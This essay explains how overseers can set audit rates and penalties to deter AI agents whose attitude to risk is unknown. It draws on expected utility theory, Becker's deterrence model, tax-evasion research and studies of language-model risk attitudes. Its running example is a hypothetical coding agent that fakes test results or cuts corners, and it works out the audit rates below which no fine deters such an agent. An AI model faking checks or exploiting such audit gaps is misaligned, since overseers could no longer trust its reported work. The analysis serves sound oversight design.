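# Designing audits, rewards and penalties for AI agents whose attitude to risk is unknown

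## What audits, penalties and attitudes to risk are

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks such as writing and testing software with little supervision. Its overseer is whoever sets its checks, rewards and penalties. Overseers can rarely inspect everything an agent produces, so they audit it by inspecting some pieces of work closely and penalising any misbehaviour they find, much as tax authorities do with tax returns. This makes misbehaviour a gamble for the agent, which may get away with it or be penalised. The overseer controls the odds and the size of the penalty, but does not control, and often does not know, the agent's attitude to risk, which is how it treats gambles in general.

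Take a coding agent that has to get a program through a test. It can do the work honestly, for a payoff of 0, or it can fake the test result, for a gain of 10. The overseer catches a fake with probability 0.2, and an agent caught faking ends up at −40, all things counted. The average payoff from faking is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 8 − 8 = 0,

which is exactly what honest work pays. An agent that looks only at averages has no reason to choose one over the other. An agent that dislikes gambles does the work honestly, and an agent that likes them fakes the result. One set of rules produces three behaviours.

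The 0.2 in the example is the catch probability, the chance that the overseer finds a given act of misbehaviour. It equals the audit rate times the chance that an audit detects the act. Auditing one task in five with an inspection that never misses gives 0.2, and so does auditing two tasks in five with an inspection that misses half the fakes. Part of the gain of 10 may be an outside gain, a benefit that the overseer did not provide and cannot take back. For example, faking the test may free computing time that the agent uses for something else before anyone looks.

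### Utility functions and certainty equivalents

"Likes" and "dislikes" are shorthand here for patterns in an agent's choices. A utility function represents those patterns as a curve that gives the value the agent puts on each outcome. An observer infers the curve from the agent's choices between gambles. In expected utility theory, a gamble's score is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of rational choice.

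Princeton's *Risk Aversion* (lecture notes, 2009) describes how to build the curve. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. In the running example, the worst outcome is −40, the best is 10, and honest work pays a sure 0. The observer offers the agent a choice between the sure 0 and the gamble, and varies p until the agent is indifferent. Suppose this happens at 0.87 for one agent, 0.80 for a second and 0.71 for a third. These are their utilities for honest work. Faking is the same gamble with p at 0.8, so its expected utility is 0.8 for all three. The first agent therefore works honestly, the third fakes, and the second could do either. The end points of 0 and 1 are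 arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, and do not affect the result.

A risk-averse agent, in the description given in Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, takes a likely decent result over an unlikely excellent one, while a risk-seeking agent puts up with a high risk of failure if the upside is large enough. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* has the exact version, which compares every gamble with its own average:

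- A risk-averse agent always prefers the average for sure, and its utility curve bends downwards (each extra unit adds less than the one before).
- A risk-neutral agent is always indifferent, and its curve is a straight line.
- A risk-seeking agent always prefers the gamble, and its curve bends upwards.

The certainty equivalent expresses an agent's attitude to risk in units of payoff. It is the sure amount that the agent finds as good as a given gamble. Suppose a coin flip pays either 0 or 20, for an average of 10. An agent that is indifferent between the flip and a sure 8 has a certainty equivalent of 8. It gives up 2 on average to avoid the risk, and economists call that 2 the risk premium. A risk-neutral agent's certainty equivalent is 10, and a risk-seeking agent's is above 10.

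### One number for the attitude to risk

Curves can bend in endlessly many ways, so it helps to have a family in which a single number sets the bend. Constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, is the usual one. Its formula is

u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax)) / a,

with u(x) = x when a is 0. A positive a bends the curve down, for risk aversion, and a negative a bends it up, for risk seeking. To get the certainty equivalent of faking for an agent with a = 0.02, first average e^(−0.02x) over the two outcomes: 0.8 × 0.819 + 0.2 × 2.226 = 1.100. Then take the logarithm and divide by −0.02, which gives −4.77. For this agent, faking is as bad as a sure loss of 4.77. The utilities of 0.87, 0.80 and 0.71 used above come from the same family.

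| Agent | a | Utility of honest work | Certainty equivalent of faking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 0.02 | 0.87 | −4.77 | Works honestly |
| Risk-neutral | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | Either |
| Risk-seeking | −0.02 | 0.71 | +3.24 | Fakes |

The certainty equivalent is approximately the average payoff minus a/2 times the variance, and this is exact when payoffs follow a bell curve. The variance of the faking gamble is 400, so the approximation gives −4 and +4. The true figures are both lower because the payoffs from faking are lopsided, with a rare, large loss.

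The "constant" in the name means that the agent's aversion to risk does not depend on its wealth. The risk-averse agent would still treat faking as a loss of 4.77 if it were given 1,000 in advance. This assumption simplifies calculation but may not be true of any particular agent. MIT OpenCourseWare mentions the rival view that aversion falls as wealth rises. An agent with logarithmic utility behaves this way, treating faking as a loss of 8.07 when it holds 50 but only 0.20 when it holds 1,000. A penalty may therefore matter much less to such an agent once it has built up a reserve.

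A single agent's attitude to risk can also vary with its situation. Princeton's notes describe a person with a safety net, who is cautious by temperament but gambles when close to the floor because somebody else bears the losses beyond it. This can undermine the penalty scheme in the running example. If the agent has only 25 to lose, a penalty of 40 takes only 25. Faking then yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 3 on average, and its certainty equivalent for the risk-averse agent in the table rises from −4.77 to +0.77, so the cautious agent now fakes as well, even though its underlying curve hasn't changed.

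### Stochastic dominance

Some gambles can be ranked without knowing the shape of the agent's utility curve. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of payoff. Faking with a catch probability of 0.1 dominates faking with a catch probability of 0.2, because the chance of getting at least 10 is 0.9 rather than 0.8, and the chance of getting at least −40 is 1 in both cases. The difference in expected utility is 0.1 × [u(10) − u(−40)], which is positive for any agent that prefers more to less. MIT's *Stochastic Dominance* proves that a dominating gamble is always at least as good for every such agent.

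The same notes also prove the converse, that if neither option dominates, some agent prefers the first and another prefers the second. This is why different agents choose differently in the running example. Faking reaches 10 four times in five and falls below 0 the rest of the time, while honest work never does either. An agent that cares only about not falling below 0 will be honest, and one that cares only about getting above 0 will fake.

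If the rules change so that honest work always earns a reward of 10, while faking still earns 10 with probability 0.8, honest work dominates faking. An overseer who can arrange this does not need to know the agent's attitude to risk.

A weaker form of dominance covers only risk-averse agents. When two gambles have the same average and one is simply more spread out, every risk-averse agent prefers the less spread-out one. In the original example, faking has the same average as honest work but more spread, so all risk-averse agents prefer honest work, including those outside the CARA family. This does not guarantee that agents who are not risk-averse will prefer it too.

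### Two reasons for the same cautious choice

We cannot tell from a cautious choice alone why an agent made it. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first, but he dislikes risk itself and would rather have a guarantee than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can represent either choice only with a utility curve that flattens as the amount of money grows, so on this evidence it describes Alice and Bob in the same way.

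Alice and Bob should choose differently when the amounts change. If each is offered either a sure $25 or a coin flip between $0 and $50, Alice should take the flip, because $25 is not enough to buy the ticket, and Bob should take the $25. An overseer who had seen only the original choice and labelled both "risk-averse" would be wrong about Alice.

Buchak's theory separates the two motives by adding a second curve, r, which sets how much weight an agent gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If Bob's utility is linear in money and r(p) = p², he values faking at −40 + 0.64 × 50 = −8 and works honestly, so he avoids the risk without any bend in his utility curve. If every payoff shrinks to a hundredth, faking is still as bad for Bob as a certain loss of 80% of the possible gain. For the CARA agent with a = 0.02, the same change cuts that figure from 48% to 0.4%, because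 any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. The difference matters to anyone who tests an agent on small gambles and extrapolates to large ones, which can go badly wrong. In a theorem that Buchak discusses, the economist Matthew Rabin showed that an expected-utility maximiser who turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, at every level of wealth, must also turn down a flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large, which hardly anyone would do.

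Experiments have not settled which of the two motives explains AI models' choices. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) say in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that they did not try to separate them. The motive does not matter when one gamble dominates another, because in Buchak's theory r never falls as p rises, so Bob, like Alice, has no reason to choose the dominated gamble.

### What can count as an incentive for an AI

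So far the 10 and the −40 have had no units. They would be money for a human employee, but could be any of three quite different things for an AI.

**Reward used in training.** During reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This does not require the model to receive or want anything. Standard methods favour whatever scores higher on average, so in the running example they would neither encourage nor discourage faking. The model's attitude to risk after training is a separate matter, which developers may be able to shape.

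**An overseer can state a consequence in the agent's instructions**, such as that good work earns a bonus or that cheating loses points. Whether this has any effect seems to depend on how the statement relates to the task. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered 23 models money for correct answers on eight tasks, from addition to sudoku, and found no detectable change in performance. The test left limited room for improvement, because the models already got every addition right and a cap on response length limited how much harder they could try on the difficult tasks.

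Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, studied how models behave rather than how skilled they are. In one game, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens according to the valuations they declared, and the rules subtracted a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for a false declaration. At 250, where lying could not bring a net gain, five of the six models almost stopped lying, but Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. In four other settings, the incentive restated a goal the model already had, for instance as a "performance metric", and behaviour hardly changed. Zaman and colleagues conclude that an incentive has to be part of the task's payoffs to affect behaviour. That is plausible, but the settings also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap.

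**Real resources** are money or computing time that somebody actually hands over or withholds. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the simplest version as a carefully worded prompt that offers a defined reward for something the overseer can verify. The model therefore learns of even a real payment through text, and has to judge whether the promise will be kept. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* treats credible commitment as a fundamental obstacle to such deals, since an AI that doubts the promise will want better terms. How much a doubtful promise is worth to an agent also depends on its attitude to risk. If an agent sees a 50% chance of being paid a promised 10, the promise is worth 5 to it if it is risk-neutral and 4.75 if it is the risk-averse agent in the table. But Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* puts the payment needed to win the cooperation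 of a misaligned but risk-averse AI as low as about 10 cents a day, an amount that people could credibly promise and build a record of paying.

A result about one kind of incentive does not apply to another. For example, a model whose behavior stays the same when a prompt promises it a bonus may still change a great deal when developers use the same numbers as rewards in training.

### Why the overseer may not know the attitude

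Attitudes to risk differ between models. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), five of the six models tested kept the same order, from most to least cautious, across three tasks, while Grok 4's rank changed. Tests could therefore give an overseer lasting information about many models, but the overseer could not assume that one model's results apply to another.

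A model's attitude to risk also depends on context. Mikaelson and colleagues found that some models choose more cautiously on behalf of a person than for themselves, and that most become more cautious when told that their winnings will decide something concrete, such as how many processors they get. The four frontier models in their test of dollar gambles also grew more risk-averse as the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was risk-neutral at $10 and clearly risk-averse at $10 million, so an overseer who had tested it only on $10 gambles would have taken it for a risk-neutral agent.

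## Working out whom an audit-and-penalty scheme deters

A scheme of audits and penalties deters an agent if misbehaving is worth less to the agent than behaving. Economists have built on this comparison since Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds that of anything else they could do with the same time and resources. On this view, offenders may have the same psychology as other people and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose.

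For the coding agent, call the catch probability p, the gain from an undetected fake g, and the fine F, meaning how far below the honest payoff of 0 the agent ends up if the overseer catches it. The agent works honestly if

(1 − p) × u(g) + p × u(−F) < u(0).

This is the deterrence condition. The overseer sets p and F, u is the agent's utility function, and g is often an outside gain that the overseer cannot change. Raising either p or F lowers the left-hand side for every agent that prefers more to less. Both increases therefore always make honesty more attractive, but how large p and F must be to deter an agent depends on u.

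### The smallest fine that works

For a risk-neutral agent, the condition becomes (1 − p) × g < p × F, so the fine F must exceed g × (1 − p) / p. With a gain of 10 and a catch probability of 0.2, the fine must exceed 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40, the figure in the running example.

Now take a CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.05, which is more risk-averse than the one in the earlier table. Putting the CARA formula into the condition and rearranging gives the break-even point:

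0.2 × (e^(0.05F) − 1) = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−0.5)).

The last bracket is 0.393, so e^(0.05F) = 1 + 4 × 0.393 = 2.574. Taking the logarithm and dividing by 0.05 gives a fine of 18.9, less than half the fine needed to deter the risk-neutral agent.

For a risk-seeker with a coefficient of the same size, e^(0.05x) can serve as the utility function, because it ranks all gambles in the same way as the CARA formula with a at −0.05. Honest work then has a utility of 1, and the condition is

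0.8 × e^(0.5) + 0.2 × e^(−0.05F) < 1.

The first term alone is 0.8 × 1.649 = 1.319, and the second is never negative, so no fine is large enough to deter the agent. If the overseer raises the catch probability to 0.5, the first term falls to 0.824, and a fine of 20.9 is enough.

| Agent | Smallest fine at a catch probability of 0.2 | Smallest fine at 0.5 | Catch probability needed with a fine of 40 |
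|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (0.05) | 18.9 | 6.6 | 6% |
| Risk-neutral | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Risk-seeking (0.05) | None suffices | 20.9 | 43% |

The last column matters most to an overseer who cannot raise the fine. If the overseer knows only that the agent is one of these three, the catch probability has to be 43%, about seven times what it would take to deter the risk-averse agent.

### Rare audits with large fines

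Audits cost money, and raising a fine often costs nothing. Becker's essay contains a well-known argument for exploiting this. He adds up the loss that crime causes to society as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O,

where O is the number of offences, D the damage they do, C the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term the social cost of the punishments (b is roughly zero for fines and above one for prison). If offenders are risk-neutral, O depends only on the product p × f. The state can then halve the probability and double the punishment without causing a single extra offence, and it saves on police. Nothing stops it from doing so again. The cheapest policy, Becker concludes, takes the probability as close to zero as possible and makes the punishment correspondingly huge. With risk-averse offenders the case is even stronger, because each such swap also reduces the number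 of offences.

The swap backfires with risk-seekers. Becker measures the punishment as a fall from the position the offender would have enjoyed, so in the running example it is 50, from 10 down to −40. Doubling that fall and halving the catch probability leaves the average payoff from faking at 0. The certainty equivalents for the agents with a coefficient of 0.05 move apart:

| Catch probability | Payoff if caught | Average payoff from faking | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
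|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −15 | 0 | −3.8 | 0 | +3.3 |
| 0.2 | −40 | 0 | −13.5 | 0 | +5.9 |
| 0.1 | −90 | 0 | −45.1 | 0 | +7.9 |

As audits get rarer and fines larger, faking becomes a terrible prospect for the risk-averse agent and an ever better one for the risk-seeker.

Becker's proof compares two slopes of the offender's utility curve. A small rise in the probability of punishment lowers the offender's expected utility in proportion to the whole drop between going unpunished and being punished, and so to the average slope over that drop. A small rise in the punishment extends the drop at its lower end, so its effect depends on the slope there. A risk-seeker's curve is flattest at the lower end, so raising the probability deters more. A risk-averse offender's curve is steepest there, so raising the punishment deters more. A risk-neutral offender's curve is a straight line, so the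 two deter equally.

Becker also used the same reasoning to infer offenders' attitude to risk from what deters them. Judges had long held that certainty of detection deters more than severity of punishment, and early statistical work on seven felonies across American states supported this view. If it is right, he argued, offenders must on the whole like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. For such offenders, the best policy usually combines a probability of detection well above zero with a finite punishment. Another reason he gave against extreme penalties is that judges and juries may refuse to convict.

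An overseer of AI agents faces the same temptation as the state in Becker's model to replace frequent inspections with larger penalties, because close inspection takes expensive human or computer time, while a larger penalty may only require changing a number in a prompt or reward function.

### The audit floor for risk-seekers

The result that no fine suffices at a catch probability of 0.2 is an instance of a general limit. Write the risk-seeker's utility as exp(ax), with a positive. As the fine grows, exp(−aF) shrinks towards zero, and the deterrence condition approaches (1 − p) × exp(ag) < 1. Rearranged, this is

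p > 1 − exp(−ag).

If a is 0.05 and the gain is 10, the right-hand side is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. If the probability of being caught is at or below that, the agent fakes no matter how large the fine is.

The limit exists because this agent's utility curve flattens out as losses grow. Honest work has a utility of 1, ending at −40 has 0.135, and ending at −100 has 0.007. Beyond that, a larger fine barely lowers the agent's utility. Even with an infinite fine, the agent would be choosing between a certain utility of 1 and a good chance of 1.649.

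The floor rises with the gain from faking. For the same agent, it is 5% if the gain is 1, 39% if it is 10 and 92% if it is 50, so an overseer who can reduce that gain may need to audit far less. The floor also rises with the agent's taste for risk. The milder risk-seeker in the earlier table, with a coefficient of 0.02, has a floor of 18%. That is just below the catch probability in the running example, so a fine can still deter the agent, but it has to be 108 instead of 40. A coefficient of 0.1 puts the floor at 63%, and 0.2 puts it at 86%.

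A scheme that relies on penalties alone cannot deter every risk-seeker unless it catches every fake. For any catch probability p below 1, an agent whose coefficient exceeds −ln(1 − p) / g will fake however large the fine. With a gain g of 10, a coefficient of 0.24 is enough when p is 0.9, and 0.47 is enough when p is 0.99.

A large enough fine deters a risk-seeking agent whose utility curve is straight for losses and bends upwards only for gains, because its utility has no lower limit. But an overseer who doesn't know the shape of the agent's curve cannot count on this.

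Because an agent can lose only so much, deterring it requires a minimum catch probability, whatever its attitude to risk. If the agent has only 25 to lose, that minimum is 14% for the risk-averse agent with a coefficient of 0.05, 29% for the risk-neutral one and 48% for the risk-seeker, however large the fine. Becker's swap therefore stops working once the fine reaches everything the agent has, even if the agent dislikes risk.

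### When the agent chooses how much to cheat

So far the agent either fakes the test or does not. Taxpayers, by contrast, choose how much income to hide. The economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modeled that choice in 1972 for a taxpayer with a fixed income. Undeclared income goes untaxed unless the taxpayer is audited, in which case they pay a penalty on all of it, at a rate above the tax rate.

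If the penalty rate times the audit probability is below the tax rate, every taxpayer with a smooth utility curve hides at least some income, however risk-averse they are. This is because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so only the average gain matters for a tiny amount. Rabin's theorem rests on the same fact. Risk aversion then affects only how much taxpayers hide. They hide less if they are more risk-averse, or if audits are more frequent or penalties higher. If risk aversion falls with wealth, richer taxpayers hide more.

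A short calculation shows what this means for the coding agent. Suppose it can gain any amount e by cutting corners, and loses s × e if the overseer catches it. A risk-averse CARA agent gains most from

e = ln[(1 − p) / (p × s)] / [a × (1 + s)].

Let the catch probability be 0.1 and s be 4, the same ratio of fine to gain as in the running example. For a coefficient of 0.05, e is ln(2.25) / 0.25 = 3.2, so the agent cuts corners worth 3.2. The same agent would turn down an all-or-nothing fake worth 10 with a fine of 40, because a catch probability of only 0.06 is enough to deter it. It stops cutting corners entirely only when the catch probability reaches 0.2, the same point at which a risk-neutral agent stops. The agent's caution therefore protects an overseer more against large offences than against small ones.

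A flat fine of 40 would stop this agent from cutting corners unless it could gain more than about 25 by doing so. But a flat fine gives an agent that has already cut one corner no reason to avoid cutting more.

In Allingham and Sandmo's model, higher taxes encourage evasion by increasing the saving on each hidden dollar, but they also leave the taxpayer poorer, which discourages evasion if poorer people are more averse to risk. In 1974 the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out that many tax systems calculate the penalty from the evaded tax rather than the hidden income. A higher tax rate then raises the saving and the penalty in the same proportion, so only the effect of being poorer remains. The model therefore predicts that people evade less when taxes go up. The economists Piolatto and Rablen note that much of the evidence from tax data and experiments suggests they evade more.

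Yitzhaki's change matters for an overseer who scales fines to the gain. Doubling the value of each shortcut then doubles the fine too. Because a CARA agent's attitude to risk does not depend on its wealth, it responds by taking half as many shortcuts, and the larger fines leave its total gain from them unchanged.

### Audits that miss fakes or punish honest work

Real inspections miss some fakes, which lowers the catch probability. If inspections detect half of all fakes, the overseer has to audit more than 79% of tasks to get above the 39% floor. If they detect only a third, auditing every task gives a catch probability of just 33%, and no fine deters the risk-seeker. Better inspections could still help by detecting a larger share of fakes.

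False alarms are different because they make honest work risky as well. Let q be the chance that the overseer punishes a piece of honest work. The condition becomes

(1 − p) × u(g) + p × u(−F) < (1 − q) × u(0) + q × u(−F).

Suppose the overseer audits two tasks in five, detects half the fakes, and wrongly condemns 5% of the honest work it inspects. Then a fake brings a penalty with probability p = 0.2, and honest work does with probability q = 0.02. Deterring the risk-neutral agent now takes a fine of 8 / 0.18 = 44.4 instead of 40, and deterring the risk-averse agent with a coefficient of 0.05 takes 20.2 instead of 18.9. The lowest p at which any fine can deter the risk-seeker rises from 39.3% to 40.6%. These changes are modest because false alarms weaken deterrence only by narrowing the gap between p and q.

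The greater harm is to cautious agents that do nothing wrong. With a fine of 40, a 2% chance of wrongful punishment makes honest work as bad as a sure loss of 0.3 for the risk-seeking agent, 0.8 for the risk-neutral one, 2.4 for the risk-averse one, and 20.5 for a very risk-averse agent with a coefficient of 0.2. The very risk-averse agent will refuse the task if it would lose less than 20.5 by refusing. The overseer then loses an honest worker, while the risk-seeking agent stays.

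Becker's swap makes this worse. If the overseer halves the audit rate and raises the fine to 90, the average loss from false alarms rises only from 0.8 to 0.9, but the equivalent sure loss for the risk-averse agent with a coefficient of 0.05 rises from 2.4 to 12.7. In a later lecture, Becker said that a state should also consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people.

*Certainty and Severity of Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2021) notes that the standard model of deterrence assumes compulsory participation and leaves out rewards. When rewards are added and participation stays compulsory, raising the probability of a sanction deters more than raising its size. One explanation is that a person who loses a reward when caught has more at stake in each audit than the fine alone. Optional participation complicates the trade-off further, because a harsher scheme then changes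 who takes part as well as how they behave.

### Certainty and severity in experiments with people

Under Becker's theory, the severity of punishment should deter risk-averse people more than its certainty does, and the reverse should hold for risk-seekers. *Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions* (Block and Gerety, 1995) compared students with prisoners in laboratory experiments on collusion with monetary penalties. The prisoners understood their financial interest as well as the students did, but they responded much more to certainty than to severity. The students responded more to severity.

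This fits the theory if prisoners like risk and students do not. But Friesen (2009) points out in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* that Block and Gerety also measured attitudes to risk with hypothetical choices and found no difference between the groups. Something else about prisoners, such as their experience of real punishment, might explain their behaviour.

Friesen therefore measured attitudes to risk and compliance in the same people. At the University of Queensland, 139 students first chose between a safer and a riskier lottery in each of ten pairs. By this measure, 83% were risk-averse, 13% risk-neutral and 4% risk-seeking. They then made 30 decisions about whether to comply with a regulation at a known cost or break it and risk an inspection and a fine. Within each comparison, Friesen varied the inspection probability and the fine but kept their product constant.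 Each student's pay depended on one lottery choice and one compliance decision, drawn at random, and averaged 30 Australian dollars.

In 16 of the rounds, breaking the rule paid better on average than complying. Only risk-averse students should comply in such rounds, and they should comply less when inspections are likelier and fines smaller. Compliance fell significantly in six of ten such comparisons and rose significantly in one. In a statistical model of the same rounds that held the average fine fixed, each additional percentage point of inspection probability lowered the chance of compliance by slightly less than one percentage point. Students who had chosen more safe lotteries complied more often, so the lottery test helped predict behaviour in a different task.

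The experiment provides little evidence about risk-seekers. In ten other rounds, breaking the rule was a losing bet on average, so only risk-seekers should have been tempted. The results of those rounds were mixed, but only five of the 139 students were risk-seekers, too few to give a clear result.

In *Who is Afraid of the Stick?* (Engel and Nagin, 2015), risk-averse participants responded more to the severity of sanctions than to their certainty, as predicted. Risk-seeking participants responded more to certainty only when sanctions were frequent and severe enough to make offending unprofitable on average. They did not when offending broke even or was profitable on average.

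The risk-seeker in the table of certainty equivalents fakes at catch probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, because faking breaks even on average in all three cases and the risk makes it attractive. Raising the catch probability while lowering the penalty makes faking less attractive to this agent but doesn't change its choice. The deterrence condition implies this result when the choice is all-or-nothing. An overseer who raises the audit rate a little and sees no response should not conclude that audits have no effect, since the rate may still be below the point where behaviour changes.

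A higher chance of detection and a larger penalty also reinforce each other. In *Theft and Deterrence*, Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser (2011) let high-school and college students steal real money from one another anonymously. Students stole less when detection was more likely or the penalty was larger, and the chance of detection had a bigger effect when the penalty was larger. The condition also predicts this interaction. Each extra percentage point of catch probability lowers the agent's expected utility by a hundredth of the difference in utility between getting away with it and paying the fine, and a larger fine increases that difference.

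Outside the laboratory, most studies of crime still find that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Friesen is cautious about these studies because researchers have to estimate the odds of punishment from past records, which may differ from what offenders believe, and because crime rates influence policing as well as the reverse. Even if the finding is right, it need not mean that offenders like risk. *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences* shows that offenders can also respond more to certainty because they discount future money. Similarly, an offender who cares little about the future loses little from an extra year at the end of a long punishment. Engel and Nagin designed their experiment to exclude both this explanation and the stigma of being found out.

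### Why people evade less than the model predicts

The most common objection to the tax models is that they predict far too much cheating. Suppose a tax authority audits 2% of returns and makes evaders repay what they owe plus a fine of the same amount. Each dollar of evaded tax then gains the taxpayer $0.98 − $0.02 = $0.96 on average. A risk-neutral taxpayer should evade everything, and even a very cautious one should evade something. The fine would have to be 49 times the evaded tax to stop a risk-neutral taxpayer. Yet many people facing odds like these pay in full.

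One reply is that the probability of being caught is much higher than the audit rate. Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the authority, which can automatically compare those reports with the tax return. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, worked with the Danish tax authority to test this. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

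Audits of Danish taxpayers found almost no evasion on income that third parties, such as employers, had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was little evasion to deter. The same people, presumably with the same attitudes to risk, were more honest when a third party had reported their income. This is strong evidence that their honesty owes much to being unable to cheat, and it supports the basic deterrence model, provided that the model uses the right probability of being caught. An overseer of AI agents could use a log that the agent cannot alter in place of the employer's report. Automatically comparing the agent's claims with the log would cover every task, and may be the cheapest way to raise the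 catch probability above the minimum needed to deter a risk-seeker.

Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, offers a different explanation. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates put the weight of a loss at 2.25 times that of an equal gain, and imply that people treat a 2% chance of loss as about 6% and a 98% chance of gain as about 87%. If the reference point is the income left after paying tax honestly, and value is otherwise proportional to money, the fine that stops evasion is 0.87 / (2.25 × 0.062), or about 6 times the evaded tax. That is far below 49 times but well above the fine in the example, so these estimates explain only part of taxpayers' honesty. The result also depends on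 the reference point. Prospect theory predicts that people seek risk when choosing among losses, so somebody who regards the tax bill itself as a loss may gamble to avoid it.

A third reply is that many people think evasion is wrong or would be ashamed of it. The strength of this motive seems to depend on the setting. In two rounds of Friesen's experiment with no chance of inspection, only 7% and 3% of students complied, although the instructions used the language of compliance and violation. In Denmark, some people with self-reported income also evaded tax despite any norms against it. But in rounds where breaking the rule paid on average, women in Friesen's study were 13 percentage points more likely to comply than men with the same measured attitude to risk. Friesen suggests social preferences or conditioning as the reason.

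The model can include such norms as a loss the agent bears whenever it cheats, whether or not anyone finds out. Suppose the loss from faking is 6 for the risk-seeker with a coefficient of 0.05. An undetected fake then brings 4 instead of 10, and the audit floor falls from 39% to 18%. At a catch probability of 0.2, where no fine was large enough before, a fine of 37.4 is enough.

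## Measuring an AI agent's attitude to risk

With a fine of 40, the overseer in the running example needs a catch probability of 6% to deter the risk-averse agent and 43% to deter the risk-seeking one. Knowing which kind of agent it has could therefore let the overseer audit much less. The usual way to measure an agent's attitude to risk is to offer it a series of choices between a safer and a riskier option and see where it switches.

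The method comes from experiments with people. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known version, a "price list" of ten choices, in 2002. Each row is a choice between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both lotteries, and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. The safer lottery pays more on average in the first four rows ($1.76 against $1.60 in the fourth), and the riskier one pays more from the fifth row on ($1.98 against $1.80 in the fifth). A risk-neutral person therefore makes four safe choices before switching, a risk-averse person makes more, and a risk-seeking person makes fewer. Friesen's students chose from a list of this kind before deciding whether to comply with the regulation.

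### The test step by step

Mikaelson and colleagues adapted the price list for language models. They kept the gamble fixed and varied a sure amount, so that the switching point is the certainty equivalent itself. The basic version goes like this:

1. Offer the model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble that pays 20 tokens with a probability of 50% and nothing otherwise. The tokens are made-up points, which helps to keep what the model has learned about money out of the choice.
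2. Raise the sure amount from 5 to 15 in steps of one. Ask about each amount 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation, so that the model cannot see the rest of the list.
3. Work out how often the model takes each sure amount, and fit a curve to those shares. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%.
4. Repeat the test with the options in the opposite order, in other words, at other stakes and on behalf of other beneficiaries.

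The curve has the form

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − c))),

where x is the sure amount, c the certainty equivalent and b the steepness of the switch. Suppose a model takes the sure amount in 10 of 50 answers at 8 tokens, in 25 at 9 and in 40 at 10. Then c is 9, so the model gives up one token on average to avoid the gamble, and b is 1.39.

Most of the newer models switched from always gambling to never gambling within one step, while Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often switched gradually, as people do. If a model that switches gradually treats misbehaviour in the same way, a scheme that only just deters it on average will sometimes fail.

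### What a one-token step can hide

For a CARA agent, the certainty equivalent of this gamble is −ln(0.5 + 0.5e^(−20a)) / a. That is 7.6 tokens for a risk-averse agent with a = 0.05 and 12.4 tokens for a risk-seeking agent with a = −0.05, so a test in steps of one token can easily distinguish them.

The test does much worse with milder attitudes to risk. The risk-averse agent with a coefficient of 0.02 has a certainty equivalent of 9.01, so it turns down a sure 9 and accepts a sure 10. A risk-neutral agent that takes the sure amount when the two options are equally good makes the same choices. Both get a reading of 9.5, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk-neutral. But for the risk-averse agent, faking the test is as bad as a sure loss of 4.77, while the neutral agent loses nothing by it. A reading of 10.5 is just as ambiguous, because it fits both a mild risk-seeker and a neutral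 agent that gambles when the options are equally good.

Larger gambles can resolve this. The same researchers also tested dollar gambles with no story attached and average payoffs from $4 to $200. A CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.02 would accept as little as $35 for certain instead of an even chance of $0 or $400. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, required about $190, so its reading of 9.5 in the token test cannot come from risk aversion that strong. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, required about $65.

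### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

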